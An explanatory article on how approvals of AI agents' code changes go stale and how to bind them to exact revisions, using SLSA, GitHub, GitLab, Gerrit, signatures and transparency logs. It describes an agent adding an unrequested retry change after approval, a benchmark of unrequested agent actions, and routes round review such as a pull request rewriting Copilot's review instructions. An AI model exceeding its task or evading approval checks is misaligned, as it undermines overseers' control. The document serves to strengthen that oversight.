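# Cached approvals and incremental review in the oversight of AI agents

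## What an approval records and how it can stop matching the work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands or sending payments. Organizations that use agents usually have a person or a program examine an agent's work before it takes effect. If the work is accepted, a system stores the approval, and later steps rely on it instead of repeating the examination. This works as long as the approval still describes what is about to take effect. The approval misleads when the work, its surroundings or the rules have changed since the review, or when the agent could have written the approval itself. Most of the terms for this problem come from software development.

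### From a proposed change to a running program

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to correct how its billing service, which charges customers' cards, rounds sales tax. The service's files are in a repository, which keeps the project's full history. The agent edits them on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main one unchanged, and saves the result as a commit. A commit is one saved step in the history, and it records a snapshot of the project's files, called a revision. In the version-control program Git, every commit has a 40-character ID, according to the glossary of the hosting platform GitHub. The ID is a digest, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. In practice, the digest changes whenever the data changes, even if the only change is one character in one file.

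The agent then opens a pull request, which is a request to merge its branch into the main branch. Automated tests run. A reviewer reads the diff, which shows what the change adds and removes, and either approves the change or asks for more work. After approval, someone merges the change into the main branch, a build system turns the source files into a program, and a deployment step puts that program on the servers that charge the cards.

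On Monday a developer reads the agent's diff and approves revision A. On Tuesday a test fails, and the agent pushes another commit that fixes the test and also changes how often the service retries a declined card. This creates revision B, which the company would deploy on Thursday.

Even without Tuesday's commit, the package that shipped could still have differed from the source approved on Monday. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the revision reflects what its producer intended and that nobody modified it after acceptance. Build integrity means that the finished package was built from those sources. The attackers who compromised the build platform at SolarWinds, a software vendor, broke only build integrity. Their implant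 added malicious behavior during each build, so no review of the source covered what customers installed. SLSA addresses this with a build platform that is harder to compromise and with provenance, which is evidence of where, how and from what an artifact was made.

Comparing digests shows whether data changed, but not who accepted them. Digital signatures can show who did. The signer combines the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the owner of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, in a form that software can verify. A signature can be valid even if the approval was careless.

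### The parts of an approval record

An approval record is a stored statement that a named party accepted a specific artifact or action under stated rules. "Artifact" covers any specific piece of work that someone can check and use: a file, a revision, a built program, a model. Monday's record for the billing change might hold:

- **Approver:** a developer on the billing team, under that developer's own account.
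- **Artifact:** revision A, named by its digest.
- **Context:** the billing repository, the main branch, release to production.
- **Rules applied:** version 7 of the company's review policy, which asks for passing tests and one reviewer who did not write the change.
- **Time:** Monday, 10:00.
- **Expiry:** the following Monday.

Published designs include much of this list, but they don't match it exactly. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires an approval to name the type of decision, the approver's role, the fixed version of the artifact, its hash and the time. The decision type matters because a person who confirms that a report's formulas are right has not thereby agreed to send the report to a client. However, the paper's sample record omits an expiry and the version of the rules. Existing agent frameworks fall further short. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of the software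 frameworks that run agents, found none that produces a signed approval record an outside party could verify.

### Five conditions for relying on it later

Each entry in the record describes something that may have changed by the time anyone uses the approval, so reusing it depends on five conditions. The artifact, the context and the rules must each be the same as when the approval was given. The approver must be independent of the author, and the approval must not have expired or been revoked (withdrawn early).

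Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, give a worked version from MewDesign, a commercial design product whose developers use coding agents. They treat a human approval as a receipt *r* and test it against *G*, the current state of the repository and the systems connected to it:

valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

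H(G) is the revision now at the tip of the branch. The formula requires that an approver on the configured list accepted this target at this exact revision, that the requested action falls within the receipt's scope, and that the receipt is unused and unexpired. The single-use requirement goes beyond the five conditions and suits one-off events such as a deployment. The formula is weaker on independence, because being on a list of trusted approvers does not show that the approver took no part in the work.

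The review requirements in SLSA's *Source* require approval of the final revision submitted, so changes made during review need review too. SLSA (2025) added these requirements to the specification with version 1.2 in November 2025.

**Same context.** Approval for a change in one repository and branch does not carry over when the change moves to another. SLSA calls for a new review when fully reviewed work moves to a different context, with an exception for well-understood automatic merges such as cutting a release branch. At MewDesign, permission to release to the test environment never counts for production. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a failure of this kind that GitHub fixed. The platform used to add together approvals from separate pull requests if they pointed to the same commit and the same target branch, so a change could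 reach a protected branch even though no single pull request had enough approvals. GitHub now counts each approval only toward the pull request that received it.

An approval can stop matching the work when the rules behind it change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the record carries a version number for the authority and rules behind it. Once that number is out of date, the component that enforces policy rejects the record, and the action needs a complete new authorization. Taken literally, this voids every outstanding approval when somebody corrects a typo in the policy, so a designer has to decide which edits count as a new version.

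**An independent approver.** SLSA's highest source level requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to a change. They can be the uploader and a different reviewer, or two reviewers. On a plain reading, a change that an AI agent uploads under its own identity therefore needs two human reviewers, unless the organization grants the agent a lasting exception as a "trusted robot". Such an exception is a standing permission, which approves a class of future actions. Independence is also hard to verify from the records alone. At MewDesign, the automation writes through an account that a human owns, and Pang and colleagues concede that the authorship data cannot cleanly separate the human's work from the automation's. An automated reviewer may not be independent either, since it may share the author's blind spots.

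**No expiry or revocation.** A system that lets people revoke approvals also needs to control who can do so. Since July 2026, project owners on GitHub have been able to name who may dismiss a review in the rulesets that protect their branches (GitHub, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026). Dismissing a review there can clear a reviewer's objection as well as an approval.

The review policy also changed between Monday and revision B on Thursday. On Wednesday, the company issued version 8, which requires a reviewer from the payments team for any change to code that charges cards.

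| Condition | Monday's record | Thursday's deployment | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same artifact | Revision A | Revision B | No |
| Same context | Billing repository, main branch, production | Unchanged | Yes |
| Same rules | Policy version 7 | Policy version 8 | No |
| Independent approver | A developer who did not write A | Nobody but the agent has vouched for Tuesday's commit | For A only |
| No expiry or revocation | Valid until next Monday | In date, not withdrawn | Yes |

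The record does not cover B, although the name, repository and date look right at a glance. The two failures also need separate fixes. Going back to A would make the artifact match the record again, but no payments reviewer has reviewed A either, so under the new policy Monday's approval is not enough to ship even the code that the developer read that day.

### Why teams reuse approvals anyway

A company could avoid these mismatches by reviewing everything again just before use, but few have the capacity. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in one month.

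The number of reviewers has not grown as fast. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. The volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The number of pull requests per developer that undid earlier ones rose, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues read that share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but call it a coarse measure. They did not directly study the reuse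 of approvals. Their figures show that fresh human review became scarcer at this company, which is probably an extreme case because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools.

Delay is another drawback, and strict binding (tying an approval to one exact artifact or action) adds to it. In the release that Pang and colleagues trace most closely, the agent's plan was ready at 05:17. The system did not accept a human reply at 05:59 because it contained extra words besides the approval phrase, and a correctly worded reply arrived at 08:03. Approval of the exact revision for testing came at 13:52, and by 14:16 the system had confirmed that the right program was running. At 14:59 further review produced a new commit, which immediately invalidated the approval and the test evidence. The system later stopped rather than reuse old test results, which was correct but came after a day of waiting. The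 third drawback is the use of machine time. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a project can require each branch to be up to date with the main one before merging, which means more builds, or skip the requirement and accept that tests may fail after the merge.

Reuse takes three forms, and the billing change could involve all of them.

In incremental review, also called delta review, the reviewer examines only what has changed from an earlier version, the baseline. Here that means reading Tuesday's commit and relying on Monday's approval for the rest. The danger is that new lines can change what the old lines do. For example, a retry may run the tax calculation a second time, on a path that Monday's reviewer had no reason to consider.

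An approval cache stores earlier verdicts or check results and returns them in place of a new check. For example, the company's test system might skip the tests for currency conversion because those files have not changed since the tests last passed. The system uses a value called the cache key to decide whether a stored result applies to the present case. If the key leaves out something that affects the result, such as the version of a shared library, the system will reuse the old result even after that version changes.

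In delayed use, someone approves an action that happens later, with no second review. For example, a GitHub user can set a pull request to merge automatically once all requirements are met. Something can change during the check-to-use gap, the interval between the check and the use. Security engineers call this time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU, and first encountered it in programs that check a file and then open it.

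### Accident, attacker or agent

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the security of agents' working environments and traces much of that literature to four underlying defects, one of which is authorization "checked once and trusted forever". The phrase fits revision B but does not explain how it came about. There are three quite different possibilities.

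Approvals can go stale without an adversary. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured this in *Approved Too Late*, using five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a network of connected devices and a dispatcher of computing jobs. They retested each approved action, unchanged, against the state of the system eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that had been correct when given were wrong by then. Steps differ in length between simulators, so eight steps do not correspond to a fixed amount of time. Control actions in a simulator also differ considerably from code changes in a repository.

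The change may come from an outside attacker. SLSA's catalog of real attacks includes one on the programming language PHP, in which someone compromised the project's own Git server and inserted two malicious commits. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends dismissing old approvals on every new commit to guard against both buggy late changes and an attacker who adds dangerous code just before the merge.

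The change may also come from the agent. Rashidi reports a benchmark of harmless, properly authorized tasks. When researchers removed the sentence stating the permitted scope from the prompt, the rate of unrequested actions by the coding agent Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Changing the card retries in revision B would be such an action, within the agent's permissions but outside its task. The benchmark did not test whether agents alter work after approval or tamper with approval records.

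Evidence about one of these causes does not necessarily apply to another. Shraga and colleagues built a gate that estimates how long each approval will stay good from how much the system has fluctuated lately, and it cut the stale share to between 0 and 1.8%. The estimate relies on the near future resembling the recent past, which is reasonable for drift but not for an attacker, and the study excludes deliberate manipulation. Pang and colleagues saw their workflow refuse a stale approval after one innocent change, but did not measure attempts to get around the refusal. The PHP break-in does not show how often routine commits void approvals. The agent is a separate case because it may have legitimate access to the systems that hold the record. Comparing revision B with the digest on file catches Tuesday's commit whatever its origin, provided the agent could not have changed the digest.

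## Deciding what an approval covers

A digest can show that revision B differs from revision A, but not whether the difference should cancel Monday's approval. That depends on rules the company chose earlier, or on defaults it never reviewed. A team has to decide what an approval covers and which later events cancel it, ideally before the first approval.

If the billing company attaches approvals to pull requests, as GitHub does by default, Monday's approval still counts on Thursday and covers the new retry code. If it attaches them to revisions, Monday's approval covers only revision A. A company can also tie approvals to a branch, so that the same code needs a second approval before it goes into another branch, such as the one kept for older customers.

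An approval can also be limited to one purpose. Gerrit, a code review system, uses separate labels for different purposes, and a vote under one label does not count under another. According to Gerrit's *Review Labels*, a Code-Review vote originally meant that someone had read the code and found it reasonably correct, and a Verified vote meant that the code compiled and passed basic tests. Most real policies combine several of these choices.

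### The SLSA review rules

SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track with four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a reliable history, with evidence of how each revision came about, and level 3 adds enforcement of whatever controls the organization has chosen. Only level 4 requires review by two trusted persons, and it is intended for organizations that want strong guarantees against changes by a single person.

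Two-party review stops one person, or one stolen account, from changing protected code alone. SLSA gives the example of the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, where a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught it. The rule takes another person's time on every change, and it fails if one person controls two accounts. Commonly, this happens when a developer has a personal account and also influences a bot that may write or review code. SLSA's remedy is to bar bots from both roles or to require more human reviews when a bot takes part. A developer who instructs an AI agent and then approves its pull request raises the same problem, since only one person took part. Two independent people can still approve without reading, collude, or miss code written to look harmless. SLSA lists all three as threats it does not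 address.

A rule requiring approval of the final revision catches Tuesday's commit. An early version of the SLSA standard described the threat but left the rule out because it would reduce productivity. A later edition of *Threats & mitigations* still warned that resetting votes "introduces substantial friction" and gave teams three options: accept the risk, dismiss reviews when new changes arrive, or keep the old reviews and have someone review at least the last revision. Version 1.2 made review of the final revision mandatory at level 4.

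Version 1.2 also describes a stricter, optional control for projects with the highest security needs. Suppose the billing company's own policy required three people to approve revision A. Level 4 by itself would require two trusted persons to agree to revision B. Under the optional control, any modification revokes every earlier approval, so revision B would need three new approvals, which could come from the same three people.

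Context-specific approval prevents someone from collecting approvals where they are easy to get and using them elsewhere. In SLSA's example, a contributor copies a project, has a colleague approve a change in the copy, and then proposes that change to the original project, which does not trust the colleague. The original project has to require its own two-person review. As a result, people sometimes review identical code twice, for example when a fix goes into both the current version and an older one. SLSA lets each project define "context", so a project can reduce this repetition by defining it more broadly, but doing so weakens the protection.

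An approval also means little if the reviewer could not see what was changing. SLSA's informed review rule requires the review system to show clearly what accepting the change would do. In one of its examples, a reviewer sees a changed image only as raw file data, and the system should instead display the image and the information embedded in it. In another, one commit in a pull request adds harmful code and a later commit removes it. The overall diff looks clean, but the harmful revision enters the project's history, where a developer's machine can retrieve it. A project can prevent this by combining the reviewed changes into a single new commit or by reviewing every commit separately. Combining takes less work, but the main branch loses the step-by-step history. That loss is probably worth accepting for an agent that makes dozens of small commits.

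SLSA lets trusted robots skip review under a lasting exception. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. The exception spares reviewers routine work, but SLSA's list of threats includes an attacker who takes over a robot that can submit generated files without review. The remedy it gives is to require two-person review for robots as well. The list also includes a project that exempts documentation from review and identifies it by file extension. An attacker submits a harmful program named as a documentation file, and the change satisfies every written rule. SLSA's remedy is to remove the exemption.

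Most AI agents probably should not qualify as trusted robots under SLSA's definition, which requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. Even if an agent's codebase is fixed, one developer's prompt can change its behavior about as much as new code would.

All of these rules protect a branch only while they are in force. SLSA therefore requires an organization to track each control it claims from a stated starting revision, which it calls control continuity. If the main branch points to revision *a* when a team turns on mandatory review, the next revision is the first one covered, and the team can claim nothing about *a* or the code before it. If anyone adds a revision while the rule is off, continuity starts over. Without such tracking, an administrator could turn off review, push a change and turn review back on, and the settings would look the same as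 before. Teams must keep evidence of continuity, and even an emergency fix that skips review resets it. SLSA is considering adding the length of continuity to its summary attestations, which would help users distinguish a long-running control from a new one.

### GitHub's approval settings

Many of these protections are optional on GitHub. If a project turns on the dismissal of stale approvals, GitHub records the state of the diff when a reviewer approves and dismisses the approval if the diff changes. The diff can change when someone pushes a new commit, uses the "Update branch" button (which brings recent changes from the main branch into the pull request), or merges a related pull request. With the setting off, Monday's approval would let revision B into the main branch as long as B met the other requirements. Administrators are exempt from branch protection by default, so the project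 also has to apply the rules to them.

A milder setting keeps earlier approvals in place but requires the most recent push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub calls this a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, where dismissing every approval would send the author back to all of them. GitHub considers dismissal safer if a team worries that someone will add unapproved content to an approved pull request.

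GitHub tightened these rules in three ways in June 2023. One change stopped approvals from adding up across pull requests. Another added a check on the contents of merges that developers make on their own machines. GitHub used to check only that such a merge joined the right two commits, so a developer could slip in changes that no reviewer had approved. On branches with the relevant protections, GitHub now rejects the merge unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would generate.

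The third change concerned the merge base, the last commit that the pull request's branch and the main branch have in common. In 2021, GitHub told users that merging the main branch into a pull request would not cancel approvals, because this did not modify code. But since June 2023, in projects that have turned on dismissal or require approval of the latest push, GitHub has dismissed approvals if the merge base changes after the review and introduces new changes.

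This can create a lot of repeat reviewing for a team with many open pull requests. Nicole Bazarova, in a help page for the deployment tool Gearset, describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge the first, and find that all the others have lost their approvals even though nobody edited them. GitHub's announcement said that approvals would survive most merge-base changes that introduce nothing new. Neither source gives a rate for lost approvals, so a team has to measure it in its own repository. The problem gets worse as merges become more frequent. SLSA calculates that at 60 merges an hour, there is about one minute to produce and review a diff before the tip of the main branch changes and the diff is out of date. Merge queues and similar arrangements reduce this problem by merging approved changes in a controlled order.

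A project can also decide who must approve which files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for files that match a pattern. The billing company could use it to enforce version 8 of its policy, which requires a payments reviewer for code that charges cards.

### Approvals from Copilot

In September 2026, GitHub began a public preview in which its AI assistant, Copilot, can approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready for approval, but this assessment alone does not count toward merging. If administrators turn the feature on, Copilot can also submit an approval that satisfies the required-approvals rule as a colleague's would.

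Copilot approvals are off by default. Administrators can control them for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and a repository's administrators can choose the file paths where Copilot may approve changes. The billing company might let Copilot approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to the card-charging code. SLSA's example of the disguised documentation file is a reason to define those paths narrowly.

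New commits dismiss a Copilot approval. GitHub compares this to how human approvals work, but those survive new commits unless the project has turned on dismissal, so a team should test its own settings. Someone then has to request another Copilot review, unless the project has set Copilot to review every push. GitHub says a review usually takes less than 30 seconds, so re-approval is much faster than with a person.

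GitHub can count a Copilot approval as a full approval, so if a repository requires only one, an AI agent's change could merge without any person having read it. A Copilot approval does not count toward SLSA's level 4, which requires trusted persons to be human.

Copilot's approval may also rest on rules that nobody has accepted yet, because Copilot reads a project's custom review instructions from the branch under review, not from the main branch. GitHub does this so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them, but a pull request can therefore change the instructions for its own review. A team can use the required reviewer rule to block changes to the instruction files until a person approves them.

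### Three policies for later changes

The simplest policy cancels every approval whenever someone pushes to the pull request. SLSA's optional control works this way. It needs no judgment about which changes are harmless, so nobody can exploit a mistake in that judgment.

The second policy cancels approvals only if the diff has changed. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, does this by default on its paid tiers. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, the platform computes a value called a patch-id from the diff after each push and compares it with the previous one. If a developer moves the branch to a newer base and the diff stays the same, the approvals can remain. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024), an add-on for GitHub, also compares the old and new versions of the change so that approvals can remain when the diff is the same.

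The comparison sometimes cancels an approval that could have stayed. In GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase*, a customer reports that the same routine for bringing in the main branch sometimes reset approvals and sometimes did not. The explanation given was that changes from the main branch can shift the surrounding code enough to produce a different patch-id. This mistake is on the safe side, but developers tend to see a rule they can't predict as broken. GitLab also has a more selective setting that removes approvals only from code owners (the people responsible for particular files) whose files the new commit changed. Under this setting, a new commit to the retry code would cancel the payments owner's approval and leave the tax owner's in place.

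Under the third policy, the system copies votes from one version of a change to the next if they meet stated conditions. Gerrit calls each version a patch set and sorts new ones by what changed. In a trivial rebase, the change moves to a different base without conflicts, and its diff and commit message stay the same. In a "no code change" update, the base and diff stay the same, but the commit message may differ. By default, Gerrit copies Code-Review votes after a trivial rebase. Under the standard setting for Verified votes, it copies them only after a "no code change" update. Gerrit marks the votes it does not copy as outdated, tells the uploader, and puts the affected reviewers back on the list of people who need to act.

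The different defaults make sense because, after a trivial rebase, the reviewer has still read the proposed lines, but the tests ran on a different version of the program. OpenDev, which hosts open-source projects, is stricter about tests. It copies Code-Review votes after a trivial rebase but never copies Verified votes. It also copies the lowest possible review score, which is a veto, to every new patch set, so the author can't clear an objection by uploading again.

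The table applies the three policies to the billing change after Monday's approval. In each row the agent pushes the result to its pull request.

| Later change | Cancel on every push | Cancel if the difference changed | Copy votes forward (Gerrit's usual settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a comment in the tax code | Approval cancelled | Approval cancelled | Review and test votes both lapse |
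| Moving to a newer base, with no conflicts | Approval cancelled | Approval usually kept | Review vote kept, test vote lapses |
| Changing how often the service retries a card | Approval cancelled | Approval cancelled | Review and test votes both lapse |

The policies give different results only for the newer base. All of them compare text rather than what the program does, so none treats the comment more leniently than the card retries. The newer base is the hard case because the agent's diff can stay the same while a colleague's change to a shared payment library alters what the tax code does. Whether reviewing only the difference is sound depends on how the old and new code interact.

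Gerrit also lets a project choose looser conditions, such as copying votes whenever the list of changed files stays the same. That condition would reverse the result in the last row of the table. If the retry code were in a file that the agent had already edited on Monday, the approval would carry over to code that nobody had read. Gerrit presents this condition as a way to avoid repeating tests or human checks. It might suit a vote on whether the right teams are involved, but is a poor fit for a vote on whether the code is correct.

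Conditions can also depend on who uploaded the new version. Gerrit warns against identifying the group of exempt uploaders by name, because if someone renames the group, a different group could take the old name and gain the exemption. Using the group's permanent ID avoids this. A team that put an AI agent's account in such a group would give the agent standing permission to change approved work.

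### How strict to be

The argument for convenience is mainly about wasted reviews. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* says that authors have to ask for approval again "even when functionally nothing has changed". This matters more when reviewers are already overloaded, as they were at the company that He and colleagues studied. A reviewer who has to approve the same diff for the fourth time will probably do so without reading it, and out of habit may do the same with a fifth request that contains something new. Even OpenSSF, which recommends dismissing stale approvals, rates the severity of that recommendation as only "low".

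The argument for strict rules is that reviewers are most likely to miss the last commits before a merge, because they think they have finished. Agents strengthen this argument because they can push a fix minutes after a test fails, at any hour, and may include changes that nobody requested. Their quick pushes also make strict rules more burdensome, since each push can cancel an approval.

Both arguments rest on examples, without data on how many defects are introduced after approval or how many hours re-approval takes. For code that charges cards, cancelling approvals whenever the diff changes still seems the least a company should do, because GitHub's default would have allowed Tuesday's retry change to merge on Monday's approval. Rerunning the tests after every move to a newer base is also worthwhile, since it mostly takes machine time. Less sensitive code could reasonably have looser rules,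 as long as the team chose them deliberately.

A team with a strict rule can also reduce repeat reviews by asking for review later. GitLab advises teams that automate both the creation and the approval of changes to wait until the platform has fully processed the commits before approving them, so that a late commit does not reset the approval. The billing company could similarly have waited to request review until every test had passed. The developer would then have read the tax fix and the retry change together in revision B, with no earlier approval to cancel.

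## Writing a record that identifies the exact work

Even if the developer reads the tax fix and the retry change together, the deployment system still has to confirm that the code it is about to ship is the code the developer accepted. The company could infer this from its settings: if only approved changes can enter the main branch, whatever is there has approval. SLSA advises against such inferences, because access settings are almost impossible to get right and keep right, and calls for an explicit attestation about each artifact. Writing and using one takes six steps:

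1. Put the artifact into a canonical form, a single agreed sequence of bytes for the same content.
2. Compute the digest of those bytes.
3. Write a statement that joins the digest to the decision, the context and the rules.
4. Sign the statement.
5. Store it where nobody can change or delete it unnoticed.
6. Before use, compute the digest again from the artifact at hand, and check it and the rest of the statement against what the situation requires.

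### Why names and version numbers fall short

People refer to revisions by names such as `main` or `v1.2.3`, which SLSA calls named references. A branch name moves to a new revision with every commit. SLSA uses "tag" only for a name that stays on one revision, but Git lets people move tags, and labels such as `latest` and `nightly` depend on this. SLSA therefore requires organizations to configure their systems so that nobody can move or delete a tag.

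Sequential numbers have a similar weakness. Subversion, an older version-control system, identifies a revision by a number and a path, and the number does not depend on what the files contain. SLSA accepts such numbers if the system documents how it keeps revisions from changing. Relying on a number or a tag means trusting whoever runs the server, but anyone who has the files can recompute a digest.

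Approving a version tag does not fix which code is approved, because the tag can later be moved to different code. In March 2025, an attacker with write access exploited this in tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files a change touches. It is an action, a ready-made component for workflows in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and builds automatically. More than 23,000 repositories used it. The attacker moved most of its version tags to a harmful revision that exposed passwords and access keys in build logs. Workflows that requested the action by tag ran the new code, although their owners had not edited anything and so had no diff to review.

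GitHub took the action offline and restored it once the harmful code was gone, and affected projects had to replace their exposed keys. Projects that named the action by the full digest of an earlier revision kept getting that revision. GitHub's security guidance already recommended naming actions by full digest, and since August 2025 administrators have been able to enforce it.

A digest covers only the bytes it was computed from. Red Hat (2026) describes plugins for Claude Code that register an outside server as a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. If a company pins such a plugin to one digest, the digest fixes the server's address, but the server's operator can still change what it returns without a commit, a review or a test run.

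### Canonical form and digests

The same content can be stored as different bytes. A text file saved on Windows often ends its lines differently from the same file saved on Linux, and two programs can write the same settings in a different order. The digests would then not match, and the system would reject a valid approval. A canonical form prevents this by fixing the order, character encoding and line endings before anyone computes the digest.

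The form must keep everything that matters, because the approval does not cover what the form leaves out. For example, in Python, the spaces at the start of a line help determine whether it belongs to a loop, so a form that ignored them would treat some different programs as identical.

Git already has a canonical form for a whole project. It stores each file's content under a digest and records the names, permissions and digests in a sorted directory listing called a tree. It computes the commit ID from a short text containing the tree's digest, the IDs of the parent commits, the author, the times and the commit message. If someone corrects a typo in the message, the commit ID changes but the tree's digest stays the same.

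SLSA requires a summary of a source revision to include the revision's ID, and lets it add digests of the contents. Recording both shows whether a mismatch comes from the files or only from their history. SLSA allows an organization to remove material from a project's history for legal or privacy reasons, and in Git this gives every later revision a new ID. Approvals that name only the old IDs then no longer match any revision in the repository, even where the approved files are unchanged.

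Because a digest is much shorter than most data, different inputs with the same digest must exist. A cryptographic hash function makes them infeasible to find, in two senses:

- **Second-preimage resistance:** given one particular input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a digest.

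Collision resistance is harder to achieve because the searcher can choose both inputs. For an ideal hash function with an *n*-bit digest, a brute-force search takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find a second preimage, but only about 2ⁿᐟ² to find a collision. For SHA-256, a common function with 256-bit digests, that means 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸ attempts, both far beyond what any computer could try.

The hash property an approval relies on depends on who might cheat. An outsider who wants to replace revision A after Monday needs a second preimage, because A already exists. A dishonest author could prepare two versions in advance and submit the harmless one for review, which requires only a collision. A company that can't assume its AI agent will behave well therefore needs collision resistance.

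Git's 40-character IDs usually come from SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit digests. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, using about 2⁶³ computations instead of the roughly 2⁸⁰ an ideal function would have required. Git and GitHub now check for data made with that technique, and Git can also use SHA-256. A SHA-256 digest of the files is still worth adding to the record of an important approval. The record should hold every digest in full. Git often displays only the first seven characters of an ID, which allow about 268 million values, few enough for a computer to search.

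### Statements, signatures and logs

A digest can serve as an approval once someone attaches a claim to it. in-toto, an open framework for documenting how software is made, provides a format for this, which SLSA uses for its own attestations. An in-toto statement has a format version, a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject lists one or more artifacts by name and digest, and software should match artifacts by digest. The predicate is the claim, such as a test result or an approval, and the predicate type specifies how software should read it.

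An outer layer called the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) holds the statement, a label for the type of content, and one or more signatures, so two approvers can sign the same statement. Each signature covers the statement's exact bytes and the label. A program can check the signature before interpreting the statement, and nobody can pass off a signature made for one type of content as a signature on another. The statement needs no canonical form, because the envelope carries the bytes that the approver signed.

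Signing requires a secret key, and developers lose keys or leave them where other programs can read them. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and a program on the developer's machine creates a temporary key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the developer's account. The program signs the statement and discards the secret key.

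Anyone with a suitable account can get a valid signature this way, so the verifier has to specify whose signatures it accepts. In an example from SLSA's draft guidance on verification, the verifier accepts Sigstore signatures from one automated workflow. The example identifies that workflow by its version tags, so the check also depends on nobody moving those tags.

Sigstore records signatures in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single digest represents the whole list. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular record, the operator needs to supply only about 20 digests. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. An agent that deleted the company's copy of an approval could not also remove it from the log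 unnoticed.

A log preserves false approvals as well as genuine ones, so someone has to watch for entries that should not be there. Proof that a record is in the log does not show whether it was later revoked, so the company has to check that separately. Sigstore's public log can reveal signers' email addresses, so a company may prefer to run a private one.

A verifier may have to examine many attestations to judge one artifact. It checks the artifact and its evidence against a policy, then signs a verification summary that lets others reuse its conclusion. According to SLSA, people who trust the verifier do not need to see the evidence, so a company can keep a supplier's name or an unreleased security fix confidential.

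The summary format has a field for the policy's digest, which matters because someone could edit the policy and still call it "version 7". Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes a product that records the policy's SHA-256 digest, the attestations it used as input, and a result of PASSED or FAILED. A properly signed summary can contain a FAILED result, so software must check both the signature and the result.

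For source code, the summary includes the repository, the revision's SLSA level and usually the branches that pointed to the revision. Organizations can add their own properties, such as one showing that the payments team reviewed a change. The SLSA text lists values only for levels 0 to 3, although its Source Track has a level 4 for two-party review, so a company may need its own property to record two-party review.

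gittuf, a security layer for Git, keeps both the rules and the evidence inside the repository. The holders of a few root keys sign a policy that lists who may change each branch, tag or group of files, and how many people must agree. Each time a branch or tag moves, the person who moved it adds a signed entry to a log. Anyone with a copy of the repository can compare this log with the policy and find changes that broke the rules, even if the hosting platform allowed them. SLSA mentions gittuf as a way to manage people's keys and to protect branches and release tags.

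| Method | Whom a user has to trust | What a valid result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement in a signed envelope | The holder of the secret key, and whoever supplied the matching public key | Whether the claim is true |
| Sigstore signature | The identity provider and Sigstore's certificate authority | Whether the account's owner was the person using it |
| Transparency log | The operator, or outsiders who compare copies of the log | Whether an entry is honest |
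| SLSA verification summary | The verifier that issued it | Whether the verifier judged the evidence correctly |
| gittuf policy | The holders of the root keys, and the approvers who guard their own keys | Whether the server has supplied the newest log entries |

A careless approval can pass all of these checks, and attackers have published harmful packages with valid provenance. SLSA does not cover code quality or producers who intend harm. It recommends examining a few platforms closely and then checking their many artifacts automatically. This suits a company with a busy agent because the close examination does not have to grow with the number of changes, but a mistake about one platform affects everything it signs.

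### The billing record

On Monday at 10:00, the developer approves revision A and signs the record below through Sigstore. The actual record would contain the full digests. The right-hand column, which partly follows SLSA's draft guidance, lists the error each entry is meant to catch.

| Entry | Content | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved for release | Treating a comment or a partial check as permission to release |
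| Approver | The developer's work account | Accepting a signature from someone with no authority to approve |
| Revision | Git commit `a3f1…d1f4` | Using the approval for another revision |
| Files | SHA-256 `90be…47c2` | Accepting different files under a matching commit ID |
| Repository | The billing repository, by its full address | Accepting a copy of the project from elsewhere |
| Branch | `refs/heads/main` | Releasing work approved for an experimental branch |
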